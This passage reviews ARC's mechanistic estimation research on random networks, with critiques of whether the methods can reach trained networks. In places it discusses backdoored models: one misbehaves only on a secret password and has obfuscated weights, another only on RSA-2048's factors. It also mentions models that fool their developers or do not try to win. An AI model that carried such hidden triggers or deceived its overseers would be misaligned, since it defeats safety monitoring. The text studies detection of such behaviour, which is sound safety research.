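The second proof needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the least favourable order. It takes about four million times fewer FLOPs than running the models on every sequence, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third proof shows how quickly the guarantee weakens when computation is cut further, although the models' actual accuracy does not change.

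Gross and colleagues trace the difficulty to what they call compounding structureless errors. The weights contain small irregularities that look like noise, and a proof has to allow for all of them shifting the output in the same harmful direction. Suppose 100 irregularities can each change a logit by 0.1. In the worst case they change it by 10, but if they are independent and equally likely to raise or lower it, the typical change is only 1. A model whose correct answer leads by 5 would then almost never fail, but a proof that uses only the sizes of the irregularities could not rule out failure.

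A heuristic estimator can presume independence here, which is why ARC prefers estimates to proofs for large networks. However, the estimate can be badly wrong if training has aligned the irregularities, while a proven lower bound on accuracy would still hold.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents another use for compact proofs, which is to test any explanation of a network's mechanism. A more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound, and a simpler one should give a shorter proof. Like ARC's mechanistic estimates, compact proofs provide a numerical measure of how well someone understands a network. For estimating accuracy alone, sampling is again hard to improve on. A thousand random sequences would typically give the accuracy of one of these models to within about 0.1 percentage points, though without the certainty of a proof.

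### Training on propagated means and covariances

Fischer and colleagues applied propagated cumulants during training, whereas the work described so far starts with a trained network. Their *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (2022) treats a classifier as a series of steps that transform the distribution of each class.

As in ARC's distillation experiment, the loss then depends only on means and covariances, and training adjusts the weights to reduce its estimated value. If the network should output the vector t for every member of a class, and its actual output is Y, the average squared error for that class is

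E[|Y − t|²] = |E[Y] − t|² + (sum of the variances of Y's entries)

One test problem was an adaptation of XOR, in which neither input reveals the class by itself. In the standard version, one class consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). In both classes, each input has mean 0 and variance 1, but the covariance is +1 in the first class and −1 in the second. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) converts this difference in covariance into a difference in means, with an average output of 1 for the first class and 0 for the second. Covariance propagation gives 0.80 and 0. The first value is too low because the method treats the sum as Gaussian, when it is always 2 or −2, but the classes remain easy to tell apart.

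Fischer and colleagues' other main test was MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so the description of one digit consists of 784 means and 307,720 variances and covariances. They found that classification depended largely on how the network transforms means and covariances from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues count the training method used by Fischer and colleagues as an early case of mechanistic training.

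This is the most encouraging evidence that low-order summaries can remain useful after training. However, fairly inaccurate summaries can be enough to classify digits correctly, because the answer depends only on which logit is largest. Estimating the probability of a rare failure would require much more accurate summaries. The method also relies on example images. The calculation inside the network follows from the weights, but it starts from class statistics that have to be estimated from samples, since nobody has a formula for how people write digits.

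### Training directly for accuracy

Sampling works poorly for training a network directly on accuracy. If the network always picks the answer with the highest logit, a tiny change to one weight almost never changes any answer on a fixed batch of examples. The measured accuracy is therefore piecewise constant. Its gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gives training no direction. Ordinary training instead uses the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model puts more probability on the right answer.

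Accuracy over the whole input distribution changes smoothly. In AlgZoo's 10-parameter model, the error rate is proportional to the angle between the line where the model switches its answer and the line where it should, so reducing the angle always improves accuracy. But a batch of 1,000 random inputs has only about an 8% chance of including any between the two lines, so it usually contains none of the inputs the model gets wrong.

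In his thesis, Wu therefore trained small recurrent networks on deduction–projection estimates of their accuracy. One of his algorithms is exact and uses Girard's formula for the area of a triangle on a sphere of radius 1:

area = (sum of the three angles) − π

For example, in a ReLU network with three Gaussian inputs and no biases, only the direction of the input affects the answer. The directions the network gets right form patches on the sphere whose edges are arcs of great circles. The accuracy is the fraction of the sphere's area that these patches cover, which can be found by cutting them into triangles and adding up the triangles' areas. A triangle's area depends only on its angles, and one with three right angles has area π/2, an eighth of the sphere's total of 4π. The angles depend smoothly on the weights, so the result has a useful gradient. Wu's other algorithm, Gaussian Mixture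 Half-space Pruning, is approximate and uses a mixture of several Gaussians, whereas covariance propagation uses one.

Wu found that training on these estimates often gave higher accuracy than training on cross-entropy, which ordinary training had to use as a substitute for accuracy. He calls this the first compelling experiment in which deductive estimators beat traditional machine learning methods. Ordinary training did slightly better in ARC's later distillation experiment, where the loss had a good gradient on every batch, so sampling could minimise it directly.

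## Whether the methods can extend from random to trained networks

ARC's researchers and their critics mostly agree about what the experiments have shown, but disagree about what success on random networks implies about trained ones. ARC regards that success as the first part of a longer argument. David Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025 because he had come to doubt the plan, and he gives its most ambitious version a roughly zero chance of success.

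### Random networks as the base case

ARC compares its goal to a proof by induction, which shows that a statement holds in a first case (the base case) and that whenever it holds in one case, it also holds in the next (the inductive step). Every network starts out with random weights, so the base case is to estimate the behaviour of a random network. The inductive step would be to ensure that an estimator that works at one point in training still works after the next weight update. The estimator would stay the same, but the explaining algorithm would revise its advice after every training step to record any structure that step had added.

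ARC describes its theorem on wide random MLPs as only part of the base case, and its contest showed that deeper random networks are still hard. Random transformers are also an open problem. Neyman and colleagues are most interested in random recurrent networks. A recurrent network can carry out any computation given enough steps, so interesting structure is far more likely to arise by chance in a random recurrent network than in a random MLP.

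ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder than the base case, and success on the base case alone is no evidence that the inductive step is possible. The inductive step must also work many times in a row, so the updates to the advice must keep errors from building up at all. If each update made the estimator's error 0.01% larger, the error would grow about 22,000-fold over a training run of 100,000 steps.

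### Compression as advice

ARC's leading idea is that the advice should be a compressed description of the network. A simple case shows how this could help. Suppose training has turned all 256 neurons in a layer into copies of one another, each outputting ReLU(z) for the same standard Gaussian z. A neuron in the next layer averages these outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. Its true average is 0.083, but covariance propagation gives 0.046, even with exact covariances, because it treats the averaged output as Gaussian. Widening the layer doesn't help, because more copies of the same neuron don't bring the distribution any closer to a Gaussian.

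But this layer can be described briefly as one neuron repeated 256 times. An estimator given that description can replace the layer with a single neuron and get 0.083 from a one-dimensional integral. The description can also be treated as a new distribution of weights, sampled by drawing one row at random and copying it. The trained weights are typical of this distribution, though they would be very atypical if every weight were drawn independently. ARC hopes to treat the weights of any trained network as typical draws from some more structured distribution.

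In the Alignment Research Center's progress update of November 2025, Neyman and colleagues sketched a general version for computer programs. They call a program efficiently compressible if a much shorter program can quickly rebuild it and then run it. Their plan has two steps:

1. Find an estimator that needs no advice for any program that is not efficiently compressible.
2. For a program that is, supply the shorter program as advice. The estimator checks that it really is an efficient compression and then analyses the shorter program instead.

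The plan depends on the hope that any structure that could mislead the estimator also allows a shorter description of the network. If so, the worst case reduces to the average case, and an estimator for random recurrent networks would be a large part of the solution.

Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, connects this idea with two measures of complexity, Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A random string has high Kolmogorov complexity, even though "it's random" describes everything important about it. Sophistication includes only the length of the program needed to specify a set in which the string is a typical member, so a random string has low sophistication.

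Winer's example is AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, a very short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce all its weights, but running it would mean repeating the whole training run. Winer suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run. He describes this part of the agenda as half-baked.

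ARC itself points out a flaw in the compression idea. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose a model first applies such a function to its own weights and uses the result in the rest of its computation. Someone could try random weights until the result began with ten zero bits, which would take about a thousand attempts. The chosen weights would look like any other random weights, and the pattern would be visible only in the result. The advice would have to compress that result rather than the weights. Ordinary networks don't apply one-way functions to their own weights, so the flaw probably matters more for the general principle than for language models, but it shows that the advice may have to describe quantities that arise partway through a computation.

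Neyman and colleagues do not know whether an algorithm could find a good compression, even if one exists, in about the time training takes.

### Whether randomness makes the solved cases solvable

One objection is that the methods work only because the weights are random. The Alignment Research Center notes that its random-product problems have no learned or worst-case parameters. Its estimators rely on high-order cumulants being small in random networks and on the symmetry of random half-spaces, and training can destroy both properties.

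The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replies that training replaces randomness with structure, which an estimator can exploit if it has the right advice. The smallest AlgZoo model supports this, since its structure allowed an estimate far more efficient than sampling. But people had to find that structure by hand, and the largest model ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

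A few results do not depend on random parameters, but one of them, the worst-case estimator from Hilton and colleagues, covers only linear operations. The unfinished work on two-layer networks with a trained second layer is closer to what ARC needs. So far, the objection holds for every network with more than one hidden layer, except models small enough to analyse by hand.

One reader of ARC's post on random MLPs suggested starting with bilinear networks instead of ReLU networks, arguing that they perform better and would make an easier first test with trained weights. Each layer of a bilinear network multiplies two linear functions of its input, so the whole network is a polynomial and linear algebra applies to it more directly. This would avoid the infinite sums that the ReLU creates, though the number of terms in the polynomial would still grow quickly with depth.

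### Obfuscated weights

Even if every trained network has a short explanation, its finished weights might hide that explanation, like the scrambled programs mentioned earlier. Cryptographers call this scrambling indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of equal length always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell which one a scrambled version came from.

Suppose a network misbehaves only when its input contains a secret 256-bit password. Someone could use this kind of scrambling so that no feasible analysis of the finished weights would distinguish the network from a harmless one.

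This does not contradict the matching sampling principle, since the advice could be the original program and the random numbers that scrambled it. The problem is finding that advice, which ARC proposes to do by watching the training process. Each time the model learns something, the explaining algorithm would add the same thing to the advice. Winer expects this to work for both scientific facts and rules of thumb, such as how to play a certain kind of position in Go. The estimator could then recognise a harmful plan even if the plan relied on a fact that no human knew.

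The answer is sensible, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything like deliberately scrambled weights. But it works only if structure is recognisable while it forms, and training might build a mechanism through thousands of small changes, none of which means much by itself. The answer also requires access to training from the beginning. Matolcsi raises the case of a company that is only fine-tuning a model it trained years earlier. He believes ARC's position is that this could make the plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

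A commenter on *Returning to ARC* called the agenda a bet on P = NP, the unproved claim that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly. A reply said that the agenda might well fail, but that this has little to do with P = NP. The comparison would be fairer if ARC hoped to explain arbitrary finished networks. An algorithm that runs alongside training has an easier task, because it only has to track the search that training already performs.

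### Inputs with no known formula

ARC's estimators for random networks start from an exact description of the inputs, but nobody has one for the messages that people send to a chatbot. Neyman and colleagues suggest representing the inputs with a generative model, for example one that turns random noise into pictures of animals. If a classifier labels the pictures, the two models together form one network whose input is random noise. A participant in a forum discussion of ARC's plans objected that this doesn't remove the problem, because somebody has to train the generative model on real pictures and the estimator then has to explain that model as well.

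Winer accepts that nobody can deduce how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice, so that information has to come from data. He trusts samples here because training has optimised the model to look good to its developers, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the outside world in that way, except where somebody has deliberately poisoned the data. ARC may therefore learn about the inputs from samples, as long as it analyses the model mechanistically.

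In Winer's simplest case, the inputs are single numbers from a Gaussian with a known variance and an unknown mean. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and we want to use 1,000 samples to estimate the probability that an input exceeds 3, which is 0.00135. Counting how many samples exceed 3 gives a typical error of about 86% of the true value. Estimating the mean from the samples and then calculating the probability from the Gaussian formula gives a typical error of about 10%.

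More samples reduce both errors at the same rate, so the second method keeps its advantage. But all of that advantage comes from knowing that the inputs are Gaussian. If large values were more common than in a Gaussian, the second estimate would remain too low however many samples we had. Winer acknowledges that the method needs a prior assumption about the distribution, and nobody knows what to assume for real text. He says ARC has spent very little time on the problem, but that it previously had no approach and now sees a series of specific technical questions.

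Chess would avoid part of this difficulty, because its rules are exact. But when a reader proposed chess programs as a step between simple networks and language models, ARC answered that an explanation would probably be just as hard to find as for a language model. If ARC is right, most of the work would remain even with a good description of real inputs. ARC also said that a successful estimator would give a lower probability of winning in games where the program wasn't trying to win, though it would never report that the program wasn't trying.

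### Matolcsi's objections

The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025) recommends three posts by Matolcsi on the objections to the center's plans. His main worry is about what he calls empirical regularities. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so an explanation of the model has to accept this as a brute fact. But if explanations may also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever it is asked to, they are useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi saw no way to separate the regularities an explanation may accept from those it must explain.

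He also doubted that an explaining algorithm could focus on the right parts of a model. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects them. An algorithm that rewards deeper explanations might use up its effort rediscovering gravity and never reach the part of the model that deceives people. The problem is harder if the model looks things up on the internet or hires people, because an explanation of its success then has to cover the internet and those people too.

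An ARC researcher who replied at the time conceded that any realistic application would have to face the question of empirical regularities. In 2026, another researcher, who had returned to ARC, replied that the plan had changed. ARC now expects to explain everything that follows from computation alone, such as how much a chess program's chances fall when it loses its queen. It would take as given only facts about the outside data, preferably simple ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact that takes up few of a model's parameters, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

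According to the same reply, ARC no longer needs to choose which details to explain. The advice would describe all the structure the model has learned, and the estimator would work through the remaining random detail for as long as its compute budget allowed. This answers Matolcsi's second objection much more clearly, but it is a change of plan, not a result. The new plan is also more ambitious, because ARC can no longer set aside a computation it fails to explain as a brute fact.

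Matolcsi has more specific doubts about low probability estimation. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. As with the catastrophe detector that had three conditions, multiplying the three probabilities gives far too low an estimate if the conditions tend to occur together. But here the correlation comes from how people write prompts, so analysing the weights may not reveal it.

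He also considers a model that causes a catastrophe only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. Testers who can't factor the number have almost no chance of including the right factors in their test inputs. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of catastrophe would be too small to be useful in training. Neyman and colleagues agree that this matters, and they want to be able to describe distributions from which nobody can feasibly draw samples, such as pairs of primes whose product is RSA-2048. A mechanistic estimator could in principle work with such a description, but ARC has not shown how.

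ARC's later results address some of this. When Matolcsi wrote, ARC's approach had only come second to importance sampling on language models. Cumulant propagation has since beaten the sampling methods tested on rare events in wide random networks. This is progress on whether such estimates can work at all, but the inputs were Gaussian, so the result has no bearing on correlations between real prompts.

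Matolcsi also said he would be extremely impressed by a single method for explaining several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. ARC has not produced one. The AlgZoo models it understands best are all trained to find the second-largest number, and it analysed each one separately. None of the later results deals with empirical regularities, because ARC has used only inputs it can describe exactly.

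### How likely ARC thinks success is

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, divides the agenda into two bets. The first is a form of the no-coincidence principle, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He considers this very likely because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly all the surprising results they have found. Matolcsi gives the Hadamard conjecture as a difficult case for this principle. The conjecture states that for every multiple of four there is a square matrix of that size, with entries of 1 and −1, whose rows are all perpendicular. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but the ARC researchers who looked for a simple reason could not find one.

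The second is the bet mentioned earlier, that explaining a trained network is not much harder than training it. Christiano gives this less than even odds. The Alignment Research Center's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identified finding explanations as the likely main technical risk, because there was no simple intuitive reason to expect it to be feasible.

Other groups have moved away from seeking complete explanations. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully understanding models' mechanisms to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier. These teams' difficulties do not carry over directly to ARC, which does not need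 its explanations to make sense to people. But ARC wants a complete account of what a model has learned, so it can't settle for a partial one as these teams can.

Winer acknowledged in June 2026 that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. He thinks good examples in simple models of computation would be a huge help, and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag". This seems like the right test, since an example of an estimator using advice about structure would not need real data or a large network.

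Matolcsi recalls that ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10 to 20% chance of success. Christiano now gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers unnecessary. Those goals include finding explanations automatically and applying the methods to models trained on real-world data. If the agenda is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
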